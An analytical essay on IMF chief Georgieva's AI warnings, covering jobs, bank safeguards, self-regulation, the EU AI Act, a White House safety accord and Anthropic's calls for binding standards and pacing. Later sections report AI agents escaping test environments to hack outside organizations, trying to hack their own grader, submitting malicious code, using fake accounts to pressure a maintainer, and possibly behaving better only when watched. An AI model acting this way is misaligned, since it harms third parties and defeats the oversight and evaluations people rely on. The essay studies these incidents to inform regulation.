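People can keep their jobs and still lose out if their pay falls behind. Jaumotte and colleagues found no significant effect of AI skills on average wages in American local labor markets, but workers whose jobs were exposed to AI and less likely to be complemented by it earned slightly less two to three years after the skills arrived. British employers offer about 8% more pay for AI skills in otherwise similar jobs. In the United States, people who can build AI systems get a similar premium, while those who can only use them get about 2%.

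Georgieva also expects income to shift from labor to capital, meaning from workers to the owners of companies and other assets. This could leave workers poorer even as the economy grows. In a hypothetical economy, output is 100 and workers receive 60% of it. If AI raises output to 110 but cuts labor's share to 54%, workers' income falls from 60 to 59.4, while owners' income rises from 40 to 50.6. Workers would gain only if their share stayed above about 54.5%.

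Which case is more realistic depends on how much AI complements workers and how much it raises productivity. In simulations by Cazzaniga and colleagues, high earners gain disproportionately when AI complements their work, and returns on capital increase wealth inequality. If productivity rises enough, however, most workers' incomes rise too. These results come from a model with strong assumptions. Cerutti and colleagues likewise assume a falling labor share in their growth estimates for the IMF, rather than testing whether AI causes one. The case for a large shift of income toward capital is therefore mostly theoretical, although the theory is reasonable.

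### Is AI like trade?

Macklem drew a practical conclusion from his comparison of AI with trade: "You have to find a way to help the losers."

The comparison with trade fits the politics well. A voter who has lost a job gets little comfort from a rise in national income, and governments that promised to help workers hurt by trade often did too little, too late. The comparison also correctly implies that blocking the change altogether would cost a great deal.

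If AI's main effect is that firms don't hire, the people who need help will be harder to identify than workers laid off when a factory closes. A closure happens in a particular town on a particular day, and the government has a list of the people affected. It has no such list of people who were never hired. A graduate who sends out 200 applications and hears nothing has not lost a job, and she may not qualify for unemployment insurance because she has never paid into it.

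The winners may be different too. When a factory moved to China, Chinese workers got the jobs and many escaped poverty. When software takes over the work of a call center in Manila, no other workers necessarily get those jobs. Much of the income may go to an American developer and its shareholders, and the Philippine government can hardly tax them to compensate the call-center workers.

AI might harm displaced workers less than trade did in one respect, because office workers tend to live in large cities with many employers, while workers who lost factory jobs to trade often lived in towns with little other work. Graduates also have some record of moving to safer work. Cazzaniga and colleagues found that among British and Brazilian graduates who left exposed jobs with low complementarity, more than a third moved to jobs with higher complementarity. People without a degree made that move less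 often. In Asia, only about 5% of workers change occupation in a year, and IMF staff saw no sign of a shift toward less exposed occupations.

### Retraining, safety nets and taxes

Georgieva proposes teaching people to use AI, keeping unemployment insurance, and running programs that retrain workers and help them find jobs. She also wants firms to remain free to recruit the people they need and tax systems to neither favor automation too much nor hold it back.

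The case for retraining sounds obvious, but the evidence for it is modest. Jaumotte and colleagues compared German regions and found that the spread of new skills reduced employment where few workers took part in retraining or apprenticeships. The effect was better where more did, but the difference was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Strong unions made a clearer difference. They seem to have protected jobs, possibly in return for slightly lower wage gains. (These results, again, are for new skills in general.)

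Retraining also requires knowing what to teach. Kirti divides the AI skills that employers want into everyday use, specialist skills such as directing agents, and the ability to combine AI with a company's own data and knowledge. Everyday use is cheap to teach, but it will soon be so common that it gives nobody an advantage. The ability to combine AI with a company's data and knowledge is probably the most valuable, but people mostly learn it on the job, which is little help to those who can't get hired. Subsidizing first jobs that include training might therefore help young people more than another course would.

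In parts of the United States with more generous unemployment insurance, employment rose less as new skills spread, so Jaumotte and colleagues recommend linking benefits to retraining. The benefits may not have caused the difference, however, and they may give workers time to find better jobs.

Taxes can unintentionally encourage firms to automate. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and the employer pays a 20% payroll tax, bringing the total to $60,000. Software that does the same work costs $55,000, so the worker is cheaper before tax but more expensive after it. If the firm switches, it saves $5,000, the worker loses a job, and the government loses $10,000 in payroll tax plus any income tax the worker paid. Removing this bias would still let firms automate where software is cheaper before tax, while a special tax on automation would stop them and sacrifice some of the productivity gains that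 could fund other needs.

Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, and Georgieva warns that AI could reduce labor income and erode the tax base. Governments might have to pay for more retraining and benefits just as their main source of revenue weakens. If a much larger share of income goes to owners of capital, they will eventually have to tax capital more or help workers less. IMF staff raise the question of taxing AI profits only for the most disruptive of their scenarios for Asia.

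### Are there only two outcomes?

Rodrik expects a jobs crisis if AI's productivity gains arrive and a financial crisis if they don't. "We don't know which one," he told Reuters, according to AsiaOne.

His argument is useful against anyone who assumes that success with AI would be safe, but it is incomplete about both success and failure. AI could succeed without causing a jobs crisis, depending largely on how fast companies cut jobs. Suppose AI lets a company do the same work with 20% fewer clerks, and 4% of its clerks leave each year anyway. By not replacing them, the company can make the reduction in five to six years without dismissing anyone. To do it within a year, it would have to dismiss about 16%. The slower route still shuts out young applicants, but governments can manage that problem if other parts of the economy are growing.

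AI could fall well short of investors' hopes without causing a financial crisis. If it still earned enough for the strongest companies to repay their debts, shareholders would lose money, but most other people would barely notice.

Both crises could also happen together. If AI became very good at office work but a dozen developers offered nearly the same service, competition would drive the price down. Businesses that use AI would then collect most of the productivity gains and replace staff, while the owners of data centers struggled to pay their lenders.

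In one of the IMF's scenarios for Asia, AI's effect on jobs appears all at once in the next recession. Firms try out AI and keep their staff while business is good, then find in the downturn that they can manage without many of those workers. A crash in AI shares could cause such a downturn. The models would still work afterwards, and companies short of money would have more reason to use them in place of people.

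## The safeguards and ethical foundation she asked for

In her post of 15 October, Georgieva asked for safeguards that would help banks, payment systems and public budgets cope if AI went badly. On the panel the next day, she talked about guardrails for AI itself, where the IMF has much less expertise.

### Financial safeguards

Regulators already have tools that can stop risks from building up in the financial system, Georgieva writes, naming capital and concentration requirements.

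A capital requirement makes a bank fund part of its lending with shareholders' money. Suppose a bank lends $100 million to data center companies, using $8 million from shareholders and $92 million from depositors. If the loans lose $10 million, the shareholders lose everything and the bank is $2 million short of what it owes depositors. With $12 million from shareholders, it would have $2 million left after covering the loss. Regulators can raise the requirement for loans to one industry only. If the normal requirement is 8%, they can count the $100 million in data center loans as $150 million, which raises the required shareholder funding from $8 million to $12 million.

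The drawback is that such loans become more expensive, so some borrowers will turn to private credit funds, which don't have to meet the same requirement. Banks also lend to those funds, so part of the risk may return to the banks in a less visible form.

Concentration requirements limit how much a bank can lose on one borrower. International standards generally cap lending to a single borrower, or to a group of connected borrowers, at a quarter of the bank's core capital. A bank with $40 billion of capital could therefore lend $10 billion each to a hyperscaler, a developer and a neocloud. If the three depend on one another through circular deals, the bank in effect has a single $30 billion exposure. Under the standards, supervisors should treat companies as one borrower when the failure of one would probably bring down the others. Applying that clause strictly to AI companies may be the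 most useful thing bank supervisors could do, but they would need to see the companies' contracts.

Georgieva also wants more kinds of investors to help finance AI. A $3 billion loss would ruin three lenders that lost $1 billion each, but a hundred lenders would probably survive losing $30 million each. Broad financing is safer only if regulators can tell who holds the investments. By 2008 banks had spread the risk of American mortgages so widely that nobody knew who would bear the losses, and lenders stopped trusting one another.

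Georgieva recommends testing banks' resilience to cyberattacks. Typically, authorized hackers attack a bank's systems, or supervisors give its managers a scenario, such as two days without payments, and ask how customers will receive their wages. Testing reveals weaknesses before criminals find them, although the bank still has to fix them. A bank that passes its own test can still go offline if its cloud provider does, which is a good reason for the "systemwide" approach in her post, which concentrates on keeping critical services running. She had been asking for something like it since the spring, when she wanted "more attention to the guardrails that are necessary to protect financial stability", according to Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats*.

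The remaining financial safeguard is room in public budgets. Suppose a recession costs two governments each 4% of a year's output in lost taxes and extra benefits, raising one's debt from 50% to 54% of output and the other's from 120% to 124%. If lenders then demand one more percentage point of interest, the increase will eventually cost the first government about 0.5% of output a year and the second more than 1.2%. The second may have to cut help for laid-off workers just when they need it.

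Georgieva told the governors in Bangkok that "a heavy load of public debt" was limiting countries' room to maneuver, and urged finance ministers to rebuild their reserves, Xinhua reports. Her post also asks governments to invest in infrastructure and skills and to protect the most vulnerable. Governments can't use the same money for both reserves and spending, and she admits they face "hard choices". She suggests that they review their medium-term plans, since AI may raise growth but also shrink the tax base. A prudent finance minister would not include the extra half point of growth in those plans before it occurs.

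In August, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had already warned G20 governments that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction (*FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026). He was writing as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial regulators of the largest economies. Hodge (2026) reports in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* that by early November the board had published 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. Firms "should consider" the practices, so they are not binding. They cover how banks use AI, not how much banks lend to the companies that build it.

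All these measures limit the damage after something has gone wrong. More bank capital would not have stopped the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organizations.

### Do governments know too little to regulate AI?

According to AsiaOne, Georgieva thought self-regulation was appropriate for AI itself because governments were not well placed to regulate or oversee a sector that changes constantly. She wanted companies to engage with society, and she wanted the countries with the biggest AI sectors, including the United States, China and India, to take part, along with countries in the AI supply chain. The press only paraphrased this part of her remarks, so she may have put it more carefully.

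The history of the European Union's AI Act supports her point about speed. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while lawmakers were still debating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models to a proposal written mostly for particular uses of AI. The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, whereas a developer can change its own tests in a week.

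But slow legislation is mainly a reason to keep technical details out of the law. A parliament can require developers to test for dangerous abilities and let specialists choose the tests and update them every few months. Companies may well be best placed to design many of those tests, but that doesn't mean they should decide whether they have passed.

From 2004, international standards in Georgieva's own field, finance, let the largest banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, partly because banks knew their loans better than supervisors could. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement, so banks had a reason to estimate low. After the 2008 crisis, regulators added a limit on total borrowing that does not depend on the banks' estimates. Regulators still know less about lending than bankers do, but they can demand documents, send inspectors and hire specialists.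 The IMF does not treat this knowledge gap as a reason to let banks regulate themselves.

Governments can also acquire expertise. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute tests frontier models and advises ministers on them. The latest British budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defenses, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Few countries could afford that, and even Britain can hardly match what AI developers pay their researchers. But several governments could share one institute, and Britain has offered others its expertise.

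Companies don't fully understand their models either. The institute warned in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Georgieva's premise is therefore partly true, but it supports well-equipped regulators more than self-regulation.

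### Can competitors restrain themselves?

A developer may want to be careful and still worry about losing customers to a less careful rival. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend three more months testing a new model (the profits here are invented). If both test, each earns 8. If neither does, each earns 6, because accidents put customers off. If only one tests, it earns 3 while its rival, first to market, earns 10.

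A company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does: 10 instead of 8 if the rival tests, and 6 instead of 3 if it doesn't. Both therefore skip them and earn 6, although they would each earn 8 if both tested. With a fine of 5 for skipping, a company that skips earns 5 instead of 8 if its rival tests, and 1 instead of 3 if it doesn't, so both companies test and neither pays the fine. Regulation makes both companies richer in this example, which may be one reason some developers ask for it.

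Real companies are less trapped, because they meet the same rivals year after year and care about their reputations. The American nuclear industry is the best-known example of companies cooperating successfully on safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and grades them against one another, because they knew that another accident anywhere could close them all. AI developers share a similar interest in safety, since governments might restrict the whole industry after one disaster.

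However, most nuclear operators at the time were local monopolies that lost no customers by being careful, and a federal regulator that could shut them down backed their institute. The chemical industry's voluntary program, Responsible Care, had no serious penalties in its early years. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental record more slowly than comparable companies outside it. AI developers compete for the same customers, so the chemical industry seems the closer comparison.

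Competition law is another obstacle. If the leading developers agreed to delay their products, they might break cartel laws, even if their reasons were good. Governments would probably need to permit the coordinated pause that Anthropic proposed in September, and perhaps to enforce it.

### Who would be left out

Georgieva's list of countries is sensible if the aim is to reach the companies that build AI. Rules that left out China would have little effect on some of the most capable developers, and countries that make chips and chip-making equipment can influence who gets them.

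Most of the IMF's 191 members neither have a large AI sector nor supply one, but they will live with the results too. A call-center worker in a small country may lose her job to a model built abroad. AI may make a bank with weak defenses easier to rob. Bailey told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Georgieva complained in October 2025 that advanced economies dominated the technology and that developing countries lagged behind, Shalal reports. It is odd that her proposal a year later would give no obvious role to the countries she worries about most.

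A small group has a practical advantage, since twenty governments can agree more easily than 191. Other countries could still receive evidence and have a way to object. At the IMF's 2025 meetings, Singapore's President Tharman Shanmugaratnam called AI "probably the most complex collective-action challenge we have" and proposed an international scientific body to monitor its risks. The United Nations was already setting up a scientific panel on AI, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (2025). Such a panel could tell a health ministry in Malawi what a model can do, but it couldn't make the developer change the model.

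"Engagement with society" is vaguer still and could mean anything from a public hearing to a customer survey. In 2025 Georgieva asked civil society to act as a watchdog and make sure AI serves the public good, according to Reuters' *IMF chief says world lacks ethical, regulatory base*. Watchdogs need information, and under pure self-regulation the companies choose what to publish. Civil society can't play that part without at least one binding rule requiring developers to report serious incidents and test results.

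### The European Union's AI Act

The EU already has binding rules of this kind. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Commission can investigate possible breaches, fine developers up to 3% of annual sales, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

Whether the fine is large enough depends on what a company gains by breaking the rules. For a developer with yearly sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. If releasing a model three months early earned the company an extra $2 billion in profit, it would still gain even if it were certain to be fined. The power to withdraw a model is therefore probably the stronger deterrent.

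The AI breakouts of summer 2026 are the first real test of these powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. By 17 October, the day after Georgieva's panel, the EU's AI Office was looking into both companies, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

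On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a more cautious Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the companies' replies. Officials also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organizations in the EU.

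The AI Act is difficult to apply here because it exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the breakouts could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but lawyers have questioned whether the law applies that broadly.

Without an exemption, a university laboratory might need legal advice before every experiment, and developers might run fewer of the tests that reveal dangerous behavior. But lawmakers probably had in mind research that stays in the laboratory. When an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, the harm is the same whether or not the model was on sale. If the exemption covers these cases, the EU can regulate a model only after its release, which is too late for the dangers that arise during testing. That would support Georgieva's concern about governments falling behind, because the law would protect people better from the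 products of 2021 than from the agents of 2026.

### The White House Accord

The American approach is closer to what Georgieva described. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest hyperscalers, did not sign.

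The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
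| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board check whether the company is keeping its promises |

One purpose of the controls is to make sure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The summer's breakouts fit that description almost exactly, so the companies and the government are at least working on a real problem.

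The dates are better than a bare promise, but they are easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor by 31 December without letting it see much, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditor also arrives a month before the company must have minimum standards. It will have to check the company against standards the company is still writing for itself, whereas an accountant checks a company's books against rules that somebody else wrote.

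Auditors may also go easy on a client that pays them. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, one of its biggest clients, before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accord has no equivalent, and the headline of *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) calls the arrangement a "giant loophole". Desai's question about who audits the auditors is a good one, though she runs a firm that sells AI assurance, and stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business.

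The accord eases the problem of competition a little, since each signatory knows that five others have made the same promises. It would help more if someone could punish companies for breaking them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The accord was still voluntary in early December.

### Testing standards and Britain's Manchester Compact

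Bailey, by contrast, thought governments should understand and control powerful systems before turning to regulation (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). On 30 September he asked governments to step up testing of frontier models before companies launch them (Lyon, 2026, *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*). At the Bangkok meetings he was more optimistic than a month earlier that countries would agree on testing standards.

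Agreement matters because small differences in a test can reverse its result. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer network in one attempt out of ten. A tester who lets it try once will probably report that it can't do it. A tester who allows 20 tries has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9^20), so two honest testers could report opposite results. A common standard would also let developers run one set of tests for many countries, which should make them more willing to cooperate.

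Testing is a modest goal that governments with different politics might accept, and it would give the American auditors something to audit against. But Bailey's sequence can't be followed strictly. Somebody has to decide what happens when a model fails a test, and a government that can't delay the model's release can do little about the danger it has found. People may also never understand powerful systems well enough to say that it is time to regulate them.

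Britain wants to take up the question when it chairs the G20 in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". The AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

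Burnham said AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", a position that differs from Georgieva's support for self-regulation. A parliamentary committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI law in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come before domestic legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but conceded that governments might have to act sooner because the technology is moving so fast.

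The three measures meet different parts of Georgieva's request:

| | Binding on companies? | Who checks them? | Is China involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The European Commission | Only through Chinese companies that offer models in the EU |
| White House Accord | No | Auditors the companies hire | No |
| Manchester Compact | Undecided | Independent experts | Yes, if the G20 agrees |

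Including China is the hardest part. Of the three, only the compact would cover China as well as the United States and India, and it is the least developed. The G20 usually works by consensus, so any large member could weaken the compact.

Governments did a good deal in the seven weeks after Georgieva's warning, but most of it continued earlier work. The EU already had its powers in August, and the American companies had signed in September. Her remarks may have encouraged some finance ministers to take an interest, but nothing in the public record links any of these decisions to what she said.

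### What she meant by an ethical foundation

Georgieva put an ethical foundation "above all", but the press reports of the panel contain no explanation of it. Her post of the day before lists three principles for policymakers, none of which is about ethics.

In October 2025 she spoke of "the regulatory ethical foundation for AI", as if regulation and ethics were one thing. In Bangkok she mentioned safeguards first and ethics separately, and she doubted whether "we are there as a society". The last phrase suggests she had in mind something broader than a code of conduct for engineers. A society has an ethical foundation for a technology when its members broadly agree on what people should and should not use it for. Most societies have one for medicine, for example. Nearly everyone accepts that a surgeon may not take a kidney from an unwilling patient, even to save someone else's life, and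 the law on consent rests on that agreement.

Her line about the gift that runs people over could simply mean that developers should care more about the people they might hurt. More care would be welcome, but hardly anyone disputes that, and it would be strange for a whole society to lack such care.

At an IMF briefing in 2025, Georgieva called "regulation and ethics" the "trickiest" part of the AI Preparedness Index. According to Cazzaniga and colleagues, who presented the index in a 2024 note, this part measures how well a country's legal framework adapts to digital business and how effectively its government can enforce the law. Both are worth measuring, but neither is about ethics, so the index doesn't define the ethical foundation she asked for. A country with quick lawmakers and efficient courts would score well even if its citizens disagreed bitterly about what AI should do, or if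 its government used AI to spy on them.

Her 2025 statement that the world was "falling shortest" on regulation and ethics is therefore weak evidence about ethics, if she based it on the index. Her doubt in Bangkok is better understood as a personal judgment. It may well be correct, but IMF research neither supports nor contradicts it.

### Principles that countries have already agreed on

Governments have agreed on many principles for AI, at least on paper. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights, fairness and privacy, and is transparent and safe, with someone accountable for it. The G20, which includes the United States, China and India, endorsed principles drawn from the 2019 version that same year.

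UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, went further in 2021, when its member states approved a recommendation that rules out some uses of AI, including social scoring (rating citizens on their general behavior) and mass surveillance. It also says people should not hand over life-and-death decisions to AI. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 but announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

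UNESCO's text is closer to what Georgieva seems to want because it names things nobody should do. It isn't legally binding, and several governments that approved it run extensive surveillance. But such principles can become law. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, and the ban has applied since February 2025.

Many statements of ethical principles already exist, but people can endorse "fairness" while meaning incompatible things by it, and they discover the disagreement only when they have to decide a case.

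### A lawful system that many people would think wrong

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses software to predict the lowest wage each job applicant will accept, based on how long they have been out of work, how quickly they answer messages, and whether they have recently applied for a loan. Two applicants are equally good at a warehouse job, but the software recommends offering one $22 an hour and the other, who is behind on her rent, $17. Both accept the offers.

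Suppose the law in this country allows employers to do this, and the system meets every safeguard discussed so far. It is accurate and secure, it treats men and women alike, and an independent auditor checks it each year. Many people would still think it wrong to pay a woman less because she is desperate.

Better testing can't settle the matter, because the system works as intended. A more accurate version would more precisely identify the lowest wage each applicant would accept, leaving them with even less pay. An employer that saves $3 an hour on each of 1,000 workers, over 2,000 hours a year, keeps $6 million that would otherwise have gone to the workers.

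The employer could argue that companies have always tried to hire people for as little as they can, that applicants are free to refuse, and that cheaper labor may let the firm hire more of them. Critics would reply that in ordinary bargaining both sides have to guess what the other will accept, while here only the applicant does. They might add that someone choosing between $17 and eviction isn't very free to refuse.

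The OECD's principles don't settle the dispute between the employer and the critic. The employer can call the practice fair because the same method sets everyone's offer, and the critic can call it unfair because equal work gets unequal pay. Transparency would require the employer to tell applicants about the software, but the woman who is behind on her rent would still need the job. UNESCO's recommendation doesn't mention the practice. A country could ban it with a short law, but only if enough of its citizens first agreed that it was wrong, or at least agreed on a fair way to decide. In that sense, ethics comes before rules, and Georgieva is right that rules alone can't supply it.

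But putting ethics "above all" would be a mistake if it meant delaying safeguards until people agreed on ethics. People who disagree about the wage software can still agree that an AI agent shouldn't break into Hugging Face, and that a bank should be able to survive a bad loan.

Her doubt about ethics is also in tension with her support for self-regulation. If society hasn't decided whether the wage software is acceptable, self-regulation leaves the decision to the developers. If one developer refuses to let customers use its model for this purpose, a less scrupulous competitor can sell them the same service.

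## Anthropic's support for common-sense standards

Georgieva thought it appropriate for AI companies to regulate themselves, but Jack Clark of Anthropic told the same panel that he wanted binding rules.

### What Clark said in Bangkok

Clark thought Georgieva's image of a race without barriers was too mild. He called AI "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the cars", Kurtenbach reports. He presumably meant that developers can't predict what their next models will do and might not be able to stop one that went wrong. He also found it remarkable that his children's toys "are regulated more than the literal superintelligence I work on".

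He is right about the United States, at least on testing. American law requires toy makers to have an accredited laboratory test a toy before they sell it, and Congress has passed no such requirement for frontier models. But toys are much easier to test. To check for choking hazards, a laboratory drops the small parts into a cylinder about as wide as a toddler's throat, and if a part fits inside, the toy fails. Nobody has a comparable test for superintelligence. Testing a product before selling it may be common sense, but someone still has to decide what counts as passing.

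Clark and Georgieva both saw some value in voluntary work and wanted the countries that produce AI to be involved. Clark said Anthropic regularly tests its systems and publishes and shares details of the tests, but he didn't think this should be completely voluntary, according to AsiaOne. When asked, he said he favored regulation by the producing countries because common-sense standards would "give confidence in the technology". His answer, like Georgieva's list, leaves out most of the IMF's members.

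He also wanted the industry to pace its development and share safety mechanisms until common regulation exists, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026). He therefore treated self-regulation as a stopgap, whereas Georgieva defended it by arguing that governments are badly placed to do better. He expected resistance in Washington. He said that President Trump opposed regulation but China did not, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026).

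### What the standards would require

Press reports of the panel don't record Clark defining "common sense standards", but Anthropic's policy documents give a fairly clear idea of what the company means, and it has asked for more in each one. In 2025 it supported laws in California and New York that make developers disclose their safety procedures. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the change of approach in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that the risks had been too unclear for stricter laws to target the right ones, but "now the risks are clearly here". He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

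| | Laws backed in 2025 | June 2026 proposal | November 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested | Whatever the developer chooses | Four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three | Similar risks, plus a risk assessment whenever training or internal use of a frontier model begins |
| What developers disclose | Safety procedures, tests and critical incidents | Incidents in the four areas, promptly | Serious incidents, with sensitive details going only to evaluators or regulators |
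| Who checks | The public and outside scientists | A government agency or private testers it authorizes | The same, plus evaluators working inside the company |
| What follows a failure | Evidence for later laws | The government can block or reverse a release | The government can also block training or internal use |

Amodei's model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Under the June proposal, a developer with a powerful new AI model would have to give it to a qualified outside tester. The tester might try to make the model plan a biological attack or break into a practice network, and would report how far the model got. If the government then judged the risk unacceptable, it could keep the model off the market.

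The aviation comparison also shows how such a system can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 Max, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators grounded it. Private AI testers would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but like the White House accord's auditors, they might be lenient with a paying client. The government could prevent this by assigning the testers itself.

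Another weakness of the June proposal is that it applies only to models above a certain amount of computing power. If developers learn to get more capability out of the same computing power, some of the models the proposal was meant to cover will start to fall below a fixed threshold. Lawmakers would then need another trigger, such as a model's results on a few quick screening tests.

The November principles fix a more serious gap, which is that a power to block releases would have come too late to stop the agents that broke out during testing in the summer. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei now wants evaluators to have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices. He has compared them to the supervisors who work inside some large banks. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators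 voluntarily, but it could presumably ask them to leave, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. That is a good reason to put the arrangement into law.

### Where the proposal for a pause comes from

Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause in a blog post on 4 June, not in September, as Kurtenbach's "last month" implies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) described the proposal the next day in almost the same words as Kurtenbach. Quartz (2026) reports that Clark wrote the post with Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's research institute. The September text is a separate essay by Amodei about slowing down.

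Clark and Favaro wanted governments and developers to be able to slow frontier development, or stop it for a while, so that safety research and society could catch up. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*, a real pause would require companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Verification matters because a developer that stops while a rival secretly continues loses its position and makes nobody safer. Cheating would gain a developer very little if inspectors could catch it within days, but the post did not say how they would do so. Anthropic's institute promised to help build the necessary systems.

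The main reason for wanting a brake is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. New models could then arrive faster than anyone can check their safety. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model takes 12 months to develop and each new model lets the company develop the next 1.5 times as fast. The next four models take 8, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 months. If outsiders need three months to test a model properly, they keep up until the last one, which arrives before they have finished testing the previous model.

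In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process had begun across the industry and had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He proposed that each company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. According to Lawfare, METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, the tasks become eight times as long in a year, so even a short delay would matter.

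Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". That fits poorly with the June post, in which Clark and Favaro asked only for the option to pause. A company can want that option and hope never to use it, but if Anthropic's chief executive thinks a pause can't work, other governments have little reason to spend effort on making one possible.

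His November principles include a milder way to slow progress, which is to make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. In the example above, two weeks would add at most 4% to the first interval and about a fifth to the last, so the rule would have little effect until progress was already very fast.

### The evidence that people could lose control

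Amodei's other reason for slowing down was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei has unusual access to the technology, but nobody has measured how likely his forecast is to come true.

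In a test by the UK AI Security Institute that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. It had left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have found the same behavior harder to produce.

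The follow-up is more worrying than the incident. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. So ignorance of the harm doesn't explain the attacks, and teaching a model right from wrong may not be enough. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may be better behaved in general or only when they think someone is watching.

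These incidents are good evidence that current models sometimes do serious things nobody asked for, and that developers have failed to contain them. They are much weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control, since people could still shut the systems down and investigate. Whether that remains possible depends on how capability and containment develop, and the summer's events provide more evidence about containment than about capability.

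People with no stake in Anthropic were alarmed too. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called such behavior "a warning shot to us all." Anthropic paused training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its tests, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions and thought serious preventative controls were still missing.

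### Does Anthropic gain from the rules it wants?

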